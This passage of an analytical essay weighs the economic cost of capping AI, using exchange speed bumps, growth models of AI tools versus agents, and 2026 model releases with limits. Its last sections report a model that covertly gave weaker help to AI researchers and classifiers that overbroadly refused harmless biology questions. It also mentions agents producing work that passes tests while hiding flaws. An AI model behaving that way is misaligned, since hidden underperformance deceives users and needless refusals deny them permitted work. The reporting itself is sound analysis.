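Budish's preferred remedy is to divide the trading day into short intervals and hold an auction at the end of each. Orders that arrive in the same interval would compete on price, so a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

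### How much the race is worth

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures races between traders on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers therefore obtained all 2.2 billion messages between the exchange and its users for 350 stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. They looked for moments when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price almost simultaneously, and some succeeded while others failed.

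The average large stock had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

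An average race was worth only about £2, but the profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the trading outside races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The effective spread, which measures what traders actually pay compared with the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, was just over 3 basis points for investors. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, assuming that market makers pass on their savings.

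Races to trade first are worth an estimated $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), though this figure is extrapolated from a single exchange. If firms spent all their winnings on speed, as in the model, the whole sum would be wasted. But six firms win most of the races, so some of the money is probably profit, which is a cost to other investors but not to society as a whole.

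### What happened when exchanges slowed traders down

With a speed bump, the exchange controls the delay, so a trader can't avoid it simply by buying a faster computer. A charge on each message is also meant to discourage very fast trading, but it isn't strictly a capability cap, because a firm can send as many messages as it is willing to pay for.

| Where | Limit | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
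| IEX, United States | 350 microseconds on incoming orders | Automatic price changes to "pegged" orders |
| TSX Alpha, Canada, 2015 | Random 1 to 3 milliseconds on incoming orders | Large standing offers, for a higher fee |
| Eurex, Germany, 2019 | 1 or 3 milliseconds on orders that would trade at once | All standing offers and cancellations |
| Canadian regulator, 2012 | Charge for every message | Nothing |

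**IEX** creates its delay with about 61 km of cable between its computers and the point where traders connect, according to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*. Delaying everyone equally would not change who arrives first, but IEX updates pegged orders, which automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges, without delay. In the earlier example, IEX would raise the price of a pegged offer to sell while the snipers' orders were still in the cable, so the seller wouldn't need fast equipment. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, therefore classifies IEX's delay as asymmetric, although people often describe it as applying equally to everyone.

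In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018), then an economist at the US securities regulator, studied IEX's 2016 change from a private trading venue to a full exchange. IEX moved stocks over in alphabetical order, so Hu could compare stocks that had moved with those that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks already heavily traded on IEX. Market makers also lost less to better-informed or faster traders. Spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3 percent, according to the summary of Hu's results in *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024).

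The alphabetical order makes this a good comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, which IEX had already used when it was a private venue. Once IEX became an exchange, American rules generally required brokers to respect its displayed prices when those were the best available, and that alone could have reduced trading costs. The effect on how well prices reflect information was mixed.

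**Eurex**, a German derivatives exchange, delays only aggressive orders, meaning those that would trade immediately against someone's standing offer. This gives a market maker a few milliseconds to cancel a stale quote before a sniper's order reaches it. Le Moign compared Eurex with Euronext, a rival with no such delay, for two months before and after Eurex introduced a 3-millisecond delay in June 2019. She studied options on French shares, which trade in almost equal volumes on the two exchanges.

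Eurex's quoted spread, the gap between its best displayed buying and selling prices, narrowed relative to Euronext's. The study's text gives the fall as 15.9 percent, but the regression coefficient is 0.0159, which fits a fall of 1.6 percentage points. Since the average spread was about 16 percent of an option's price, the spread shrank by roughly a tenth. The effective spread fell by 0.6 percentage points. Trading volume fell by about 5 percent, and depth, the quantity on offer at the best price, did not change significantly.

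This comparison would understate the benefit if Eurex's delay also improved trading on Euronext. Le Moign therefore made a second comparison over six months, using options that trade only on Euronext as the benchmark. For options available on both exchanges, quoted spreads fell by an estimated 8.5 percentage points on Eurex and 7.2 on Euronext, while depth rose by an estimated 17 percent on Eurex and 24 percent on Euronext. Effective spreads did not change significantly on either exchange.

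The large improvement on Euronext is surprising, because the delay did not apply there. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved from Eurex increased competition. Something unrelated may instead have widened spreads in the benchmark options, which would make both exchanges seem to improve. The difference between the two exchanges, 1.3 points, is close to the first estimate and easier to trust. Eurex was evidently satisfied, since by February 2022 it had extended the delay to all its options on shares and stock indexes.

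The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha relaunched in September 2015 with a random delay and a paid exemption. Traders could post and cancel offers without delay if they paid a higher fee and offered a minimum number of shares, 500 or 700 for most stocks. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) explains how fast traders used the exemption to avoid large investors.

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 5,000 shares, and five exchanges each display 1,000. The fund's software sends orders to all five at once. A fast trader with an offer on Alpha sees the fund buying on the other exchanges and cancels the offer before the fund's order gets through Alpha's delay. Before the relaunch, about 15 percent of the shares displayed on Alpha disappeared without trading once orders began to reach any exchange, compared with about two-thirds afterward. At those rates, the fund would get about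 330 shares on Alpha instead of 850, and would probably have to pay more for the rest.

Traders who posted offers on Alpha earned over 1 cent more per share. On other exchanges, market makers lost 0.3 cents more per share to orders that moved the price, because those exchanges were left with more of the large orders. Across the Canadian market, spreads widened by about 0.2 cents. The increase came entirely from stocks with few shares on offer at the best price, whose spreads widened by 0.3 to 0.45 cents. A single large order could easily move the price of these stocks.

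Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a 2022 study that instead found the relaunch had a neutral to slightly positive effect on the whole market, with slightly lower effective spreads and more depth. Alpha had also changed its fees, which may have attracted small investors' orders, and the reviewers think researchers have not separated the effects of the two changes. But Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with another Canadian exchange that had similar fees and no delay, and found that fast traders who posted offers did better on Alpha while slower ones did worse. This is fairly strong evidence that the exemption favored fast traders, though the effect on everyone's costs remains uncertain.

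In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms for each message they sent, including cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan found in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013) that message traffic then fell by 30 percent and the average spread rose by 9 percent. Small investors also earned less on the standing offers they posted.

### Why some limits helped and others didn't

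Fast traders use their speed to snipe other traders' stale quotes and to update their own. Sniping raises costs for investors, but fast updating lowers them, because a market maker who can cancel quickly can offer a narrower spread. A limit is therefore more likely to help if it slows sniping without slowing updating.

The message fee had nearly the opposite effect. It fell mostly on market makers, because they may revise an offer many times before anyone accepts it, while a sniper needs only one order for each race. Market makers responded by quoting less.

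IEX and Eurex slowed snipers' orders but not the price changes or cancellations that protect against them. Aquis, a European exchange, went further in 2016 by banning firms that trade with their own money from accepting other people's offers. A study cited by Aramian and Comerton-Forde found that spreads on Aquis fell 11 percent and depth at the best European price doubled, with no harm to other exchanges.

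Alpha also protected standing offers, but only those of traders who paid the fee and met the minimum size. The exemption was useful mainly to firms that could react within about a millisecond. It also helped them avoid trading with ordinary investors who needed more shares than one exchange displayed. Eurex's delay could in principle be used in the same way, but probably with less opportunity. An option bought on Eurex isn't interchangeable with one bought on Euronext, so investors have less reason to split an order between them.

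Even treatment therefore means that anyone who posts an offer gets the same protection, without having to buy it or own fast equipment. It doesn't require delaying every message by the same amount, because that would leave the race as it was.

### Moving away, paying and buying more speed

The simplest workaround is to trade somewhere else. In the third quarter of 2026, ten years after it became an exchange, IEX handled 4.3 percent of all US share trading and 8.6 percent of trading on exchanges. The second figure excludes private venues and brokers' internal trades.

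IEX has been growing, however, and had 6 percent of on-exchange trading at the end of 2025, according to Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). Some of the growth probably comes from its prices, since *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share* (Basar, 2025) reports that IEX's share of displayed trading tripled after it introduced new pricing tiers. Its small overall share also doesn't prove that most investors dislike the delay. Exchanges earn a good deal of revenue from fast traders, so they have a reason not to offer a delay.

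When fast traders leave a delayed exchange, they may raise costs at the exchange they move to. Le Moign describes a model in which better-informed traders move to the undelayed exchange and spreads there widen. Investors as a whole end up worse off in the model, partly because those who stay have to wait for their trades. After Eurex introduced its delay, spreads on Euronext appeared to narrow instead, but there were some signs of migration. Le Moign treated trades within ten microseconds of each other as a sign of very fast trading. Their share of volume rose from 26 to 35 percent on Euronext and slipped from 17 to 16 percent on Eurex. Her regressions also showed the fall on Eurex, but no significant rise on Euronext.

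Alpha built a second workaround into its design by charging a fee for exemption from the delay. An exchange that sells an exemption profits from the advantage its own delay creates. Even without an exemption, exchanges may profit from selling faster connections. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that fast traders' demand for these connections can increase with the length of the delay.

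Firms can also respond by buying even faster equipment, because the first order to get through the delay still wins. How a delay changes this spending is hard to observe in real markets, so Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested it in a laboratory at the University of Toronto. Before a profitable opportunity appeared in each round, participants decided how much of their money to invest in speed and how much to keep in cash.

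Participants invested an average of 75 percent of their money in speed without a delay and 66 percent with one. Delaying everyone had little effect, but a delay that spared market makers reduced investment by 20 percent. Longer delays reduced it further. The researchers had warned that a random delay might increase spending, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that the experiment found no significant difference between random and fixed delays.

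The laboratory evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that speed bumps make firms spend more, but it also suggests that they won't end the race. Participants in an experiment risk small sums, and a real firm that has already built a network of microwave towers may behave differently. Some competition could also take another form. In the model in *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018), a delay like IEX's can lower transaction costs but typically raises queuing costs, which arise because orders at the same price have to wait in line.

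### When a cap costs society nothing

In the worked example of six firms, a delay that ended sniping would save investors $91 an hour. The firms would lose that income but would no longer need equipment costing $90 an hour, so they would be only slightly worse off. The cap would destroy all of the value of the firms' speed as measured by their revenue, but it would save society as a whole $90 an hour. This resembles Hirshleifer's case of the trader who learns the future before anyone else, except that here the head start lasts only microseconds.

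Real speed bumps achieve much less, because they leave some of the race for speed in place and cover only part of the market. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that delays benefit the exchanges that use them, but that their effect on whole markets is still unclear. They also warn that if many exchanges adopted different delays, investors would find it harder to get the best price. If all exchanges had the same delay, fast traders couldn't avoid it by switching exchanges, but nobody has tested this.

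The argument also depends on capping only the positional part of a capability, and it applies to AI only as far as AI's abilities are positional. Some of the speed in trading is not positional. Aquilina and colleagues note that the change from human traders to computers clearly made trading cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. A delay of 350 microseconds keeps almost all of those gains, but a cap that slowed trading to the pace of people shouting on an exchange floor would lose much of them.

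## What growth models say about keeping AI a tool

No government has limited a whole economy to AI tools, so economists can only estimate the loss with models. In a model by Sytsma, published by the research institute RAND, an economy with AI agents is on average 3.55 times as large in 2045 as one with only AI tools. That average implies that a cap would destroy most of the value, though other statistics from the same simulations imply a much smaller loss. The model also leaves out several things that would help tools or hold agents back.

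### The two economies

Sytsma compares a "Tool World", in which AI never fully replaces a worker, with an "Agent World", in which AI can do any job that a person can and firms run as many copies as they can pay for. Yearly output Y in the Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. The Agent World adds AI workers:

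Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65.

Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of people each agent can replace, from 1 to 10.

Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate of A = λR / A^φ.

R is total research effort, λ sets how productive research is, and φ, about 0.45, sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. (Sytsma's printed equation multiplies by A^φ, but his explanation that a higher φ makes ideas harder to find requires dividing by it.) In the Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In the Agent World, firms can keep adding AI researchers, each of which does the work of 1 to 20 people.

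Firms create agents by buying computers, on which they spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP. The price of computing falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing can also increase the number of agents that each computer supports, by a factor of up to 26. In the most favorable case, a dollar would pay for more than 600 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025. The agents raise output, which pays for more computers and so for more agents, a feedback loop that the Tool World doesn't have.

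### From 1,000 simulations to a share lost

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| Economy | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean size in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

How much a cap would destroy depends on which of these figures one uses.

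| Measure | Share lost by keeping AI a tool |
|---|---|
| GDP in 2045, mean ratio of 3.55 | 72% |
| GDP in 2045, from mean growth rates | 52% |
| GDP in 2045, from median growth rates | 40% |
| All output through 2045, discounted and adjusted for risk | 9–19% |
| What AI adds to mean GDP in 2045 | 99% |

The mean ratio is high because the agents' economy explodes in a few runs, becoming hundreds of times larger or more. Suppose agents made the economy 1.65 times as large in nine runs out of ten and 21 times as large in the tenth. The mean ratio would be about 3.6, although using tools instead would reduce output by only about 40 percent in nine of the ten runs.

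Sytsma's results follow a similar pattern. At the median growth rates, the economy with agents grows to 2.46 times its starting size over 20 years and the economy with tools to 1.49 times, a ratio of 1.65. The median describes a typical run, but the mean is a better guide to expected output across all the runs.

The loss looks smaller still over the whole period, because the two economies start out equal and most of the gap opens late. Sytsma discounts future output by 8 percent a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. He finds that the economy with tools would need 10 to 23 percent more output to be as good as the one with agents, a loss of 9 to 19 percent, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk.

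The last row compares both economies with the one without AI. Tools add 0.03 to its size and agents add 2.68, so tools capture about 1 percent of the agents' mean gain. At the median growth rates, they capture about 6 percent. By this measure, a cap destroys nearly all the value, whether one uses the mean or the median.

None of these figures is a forecast. Sytsma labels most of the quantities that describe agents "highly speculative" or "pure speculation". The number of agents a unit of computing can support varies a thousandfold between runs, and it explains more of the growth gap than anything else. Using a different range for that number would change the mean and could change the median.

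### Why tools do so badly in the model

In Sytsma's model, AI tools raise output only through research, which gradually improves technology for everyone. A programmer with an AI assistant writes no more code than one without. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of tasks, but applies them only to research. If every worker became that much more productive, the model's production function would give 9 to 36 percent more output from the same capital, compared with the 3 percent that tools add in the simulations. A 36 percent gain could reduce the loss at the median from 40 percent to 18 percent, provided that the tools did not also help the people who work alongside agents.

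In any given run, the tools also help a researcher no more in 2045 than in 2025. Drexler and Bengio, by contrast, propose systems with superhuman ability that would not act as independent agents. Suppose such a system made researchers ten times as productive. Technology would at first grow by about 9 percent a year instead of 0.9, then slow as ideas became harder to find. A rough calculation with the research equation puts technology in 2045 at more than three times its level without AI, enough to more than double output. Sytsma's Tool World is therefore closer to a world with weak AI than to one with strong AI under a cap.

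*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) uses a model to compare autonomous AI, which can work alone or give advice, with AI that technology or regulation restricts to giving advice. In the model, total output is higher with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable workers do better under the restriction because they get help with hard problems from a system that cannot compete for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers do worse under the restriction because the AI competes with them as an adviser without taking over their routine work.

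The Agent World generously assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people, and that the economy absorbs them without unemployment or unrest. Its equations don't cap the number of agents at what the electricity supply could support. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the economic gain.

Even so, the tools' economy grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little computing power. Sytsma's equation for the Agent World also leaves out the boost that tools give human researchers. If researchers kept that boost, the agents' economy would be unlikely to fall behind. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Gwern's argument that an agent cannot do worse than a tool because it can always choose to act as one.

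Sytsma also finds that the largest gains appear only when agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. In those runs, the economy with agents is growing faster than the economy with tools by 2045, by more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year depending on the passage. The gain is small when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, and Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

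Much of this threshold comes from expressing the number of agents as a percentage. For every 100 human researchers, a share of 10 percent means 11 agents, 50 percent means 100, and 90 percent means 900. Going from 10 to 50 percent less than doubles the research workforce, but going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five. The runs with the highest shares also tend to have drawn efficient agents or heavy spending on computers. The runs don't show what would happen if a government capped agents at half of all research.

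### If some work still needs people

In the Agent World, more agents can make up for a shortage of any kind of human work. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead assumes that every task in the economy is essential and that extra work on one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Faster design work, for example, does little for a builder who is waiting for an electrician. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links".

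Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. In their model, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. About two thirds of GDP is paid to labor, and they assume that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for work that a person could do remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by slightly less than a fifth.

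The same formula gives the maximum a country could lose by keeping AI out of that work altogether. A country that allowed AI tools would lose less.

| Ease of substitution, σ | Output with infinite productivity in a third of the economy | Greatest possible loss from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times | 13% |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 0.75 | 3.38 times | 70% |

At σ = 1 the gain is infinite, so whether a cap destroys most of the value depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), disagreement over such bottlenecks largely explains why economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers and executives do.

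The formula leaves out new investment and the possibility that AI speeds up research. Jones and Tonetti include both in a larger model and compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3 percent of them. They assume machines can't do that 3 percent, but a law reserving those tasks for people would have a similar effect.

When Jones and Tonetti base the model on American private business since 1950, the two futures look the same for 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend in either case, so the law would barely reduce income for decades. They also run a version in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and full automation makes income infinite before 2060. Reserving 3 percent of tasks for people would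 by then give up nearly all of that income. The slower version extrapolates from automation that happened almost entirely before AI agents existed, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

### If people have to check the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the scarcest human work will be checking what agents have done. In their model, the economy's capacity for work that can be measured is

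human hours + v × agents' work,

where v is the share of the agents' work that people can afford to check. The cost of checking a task rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes for mistakes to show, and falls with the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years. As computing gets cheaper, agents can do more, but people's capacity to check doesn't grow with it.

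Adding v to Sytsma's production function shows how much this could matter. Suppose capital and technology stay constant, and an economy has 100 human workers and enough agents to do the work of 900 more.

| Share of agents' work that people can check | Output with agents (people alone = 1) | Share lost without agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 67% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 49% |
| 5% | 1.3 | 21% |

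Unchecked work can also do harm. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. They calculate the resources wasted this way as (1 − τ)(1 − v) × agents' work, where τ is the degree to which agents do what people actually want. Until the failure is discovered, GDP includes the software as if it were sound. GDP would then overstate the value of uncapped agents, and so the loss from capping them.

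The model is theoretical and includes no estimate of v. It also assigns no productive value to unchecked work, even when the work is correct. That seems too harsh, since people benefit every day from correct answers they never check. Some work is also easy to check. Catalini and colleagues mention mathematical proofs and protein structures, which people can confirm without understanding how the AI found them.

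Checking may also become harder over time. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and firms that give this work to agents may train too few experts to replace those who retire. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute. They are wary of having one AI system check another, because both may miss the same mistakes.

They don't conclude that AI should remain a tool. They want to make firms liable for harm and to improve the means of checking, and they propose a limit on the total amount of agents' work:

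agents' work ≤ X / ((1 − τ)(1 − v)),

where X is the largest amount of waste and hidden risk that society will accept. If people learned to check 60 percent of the work instead of 20 percent, the limit would double. Such a cap would cost less than keeping AI a tool, because it would leave room for the agents whose work people could check.

### How much safety would justify the loss?

Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, so he asks how large the benefits outside the model would have to be to make tools the better choice. He finds that, through 2045, they would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure applies to a very risk-averse decision-maker, who gives less weight to the few runs in which agents make the economy grow explosively. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

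Sytsma calls the threshold through 2045 "relatively modest", given that a catastrophe could kill everyone. American estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of death imply a value of about $10 million per life, which is more than 100 times GDP per person. At that rate, benefits of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP are worth as much as lowering everyone's chance of death by roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points. If agents raised the risk of extinction by more than that, tools would be better on Sytsma's figures through 2045. The calculation counts only people alive today.

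Sytsma also estimates that if agents can start to multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 percent of GDP at the median, or 5 percent for each month. He suggests that a two-year delay would therefore cost as much as the lowest of his safety thresholds. But his method moves the economy's whole path forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. Moving ordinary growth of 2 percent forward by a year would be worth about 20 percent of GDP by the same method, so perhaps a third of the estimated cost has little to do with agents.

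Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks directly how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. An earlier version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out the calculations. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

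δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, so society should stop at once. With a risk of 1 percent it is 6 percent, so society should continue until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the value falls slowly, as in the logarithmic formula economists often use, society should continue for 40 years. Over that time, consumption would grow 55-fold and the chance of extinction would be one in three. If the value falls faster, at a rate Jones considers more realistic, society should stop after 4.5 years, by which point it would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

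In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting to adopt AI rather than continue with ordinary growth of 2 percent.

| What AI delivers | Extra consumption loses value slowly | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

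In the two right-hand columns, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because consumption can add only a limited amount to a person's well-being. By the same reasoning, a cap could remove most of GDP without removing most of people's well-being. In the middle column, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. If consumption grew in line with GDP, Sytsma's mean ratio of 3.55 would give a well-being of about 6.3 with tools and 6.8 with agents in 2045. A cap that reduced GDP by 72 percent would then reduce well-being by only about 7 percent, or about 17 percent with the logarithmic formula. These are averages, and the poor would gain much more from growth than the rich, so they would also lose more from a cap.

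Longer lives change the result because they don't lose value as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate, accepting a risk of more than one in four could be worthwhile even in the right-hand column. However, Jones compares AI with no AI. If tools could deliver most of the medical progress, as Aguirre and Bengio expect, only the benefits agents added beyond that could justify their extra risk. If medical progress depended on agents, keeping AI a tool would give up far more value than the GDP figures suggest.

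Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large economic gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, but may bring the dangers sooner. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth while other tasks held the economy back, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, a cap on agents would give up the least economic gain in its early years, when it might already prevent serious harm.

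## What has happened to AI systems released with limits

Developers have released AI systems with limits on what they learn, who may use them, which questions they answer and what they can do. These cases cover months rather than decades, but they involve real users. In the best-documented case, a limit affected fewer than one session in twenty overall but almost every question about biology. The developer said the limit caught many harmless questions, which means much of the loss came from imprecise targeting.

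### Leaving a subject out of training

A developer can filter a language model's training data by using software to delete documents on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a virus more contagious. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can often remove safeguards that the developer added after training. Restoring knowledge that the model never had is harder, because the user has to find the missing material and train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

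Strictly speaking, filtering training data weakens a model rather than capping it, since it leaves no hidden capability to unlock. How much value is lost depends on what else the model would have learned from the deleted text. Instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, can also help someone make a live vaccine. A filtered model can still read a paper that a user gives it, which recovers some of the lost usefulness but also weakens the protection.

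Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 5, a commercial model released in July 2026. It kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic disclosed little else about how it built the model, so outsiders can't tell how much ability this removed. The product clearly still had value to customers. Businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5 than on Anthropic's more capable and more expensive Claude Fable 5, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Anthropic still needed its other limits, and an older model answers requests to Opus 5 that look like a cybersecurity risk.

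### Limiting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, the program, called Project Glasswing, had roughly 50 vetted partners, who had found more than 10,000 possible serious flaws by June.

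Nobody has published an estimate of what everyone else would have paid for access. Society may have lost little in finding software flaws, because the benefit doesn't depend much on how many people have the model. If one partner finds and fixes a flaw in a popular web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer. Wider access would also have helped attackers look for the same flaws. The excluded users probably lost more in ordinary programming and science, where a partner's work did little for them. For these uses, the restriction amounted to a delay of about two months, since a public version followed in June.

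### Sending some questions to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity limits. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing system, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fable could have answered these requests, so this is a capability cap in the strict sense.

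Anthropic said in its launch post that early data showed such a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that Fable performed as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found much higher fallback rates on some tests.

| What people asked Fable 5 to do | Share that it refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, by Anthropic's count | Under 5% |
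| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of 10 tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable twice, once with a weaker model answering whatever Fable refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Without this fallback, the overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, a loss of 40 percent. Programmers who build Fable into their own software receive refusals unless they set up the fallback themselves.

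Neither score shows how Fable would have performed without the cap. Tests of Mythos 5 could have shown this, but independent testers had no access to it. The earlier formula for the gross loss, q(1 − r), gives a rough estimate. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks that it completed without Opus, while Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8 percent. If the ratio of these pass rates reflects relative value, Opus delivers 69 percent of Fable's value on any request it takes over.

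| Share of a user's work that falls back | Loss as a share of all Fable's value | Loss as a share of what Fable adds over Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 35% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 31% | 100% |

A typical user loses little by either measure. A biologist loses everything the new model adds, but can still use a capable older one.

These figures are rough because the two pass rates come from partly different tasks, and 5 percent of sessions may hold more or less than 5 percent of the value. Some of the blocked work probably also depends more on ability than the test does. Anthropic says its protein designers completed parts of the drug-design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. The launch post doesn't include a figure for how much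 Opus speeds up drug design, but if the speedup is very small, a drug designer would lose far more than 31 percent.

### What users complained about

Users mainly complained that the classifiers caught too much. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards "overly broad". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. He did not say how many left.

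The fallback's design adds to the inconvenience. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes it back, after which the same request may trigger another switch. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable answers, including those about biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

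A different limit caused more anger. Fable deliberately gave less effective help to people building advanced language models, at first without telling them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry" over this policy, which Anthropic had disclosed only in a long technical document. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

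A hidden cap can harm users more than a visible one that blocks the same requests. Users who see a notice can take the question to another system. Without a notice, they may spend hours trying to fix a poor answer, and may also start to doubt good ones.

### How much of the loss was poor aim

Some of Fable's fallbacks kept dangerous help from people who might misuse it, but others affected harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. A more accurate classifier could prevent these mistaken fallbacks without weakening the cap.

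Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier release, and it blocked almost all biology requests.

By August the company had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches both harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If so, the cap was poorly targeted at launch, and a well-targeted one would have allowed most of the requests that fell back.

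However, the update probably recovered less than 85 percent of the lost value. It mostly affected everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, and Opus could presumably answer many of those well. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, though those are the ones for which a scientist would most want the stronger model. Anthropic said in August that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

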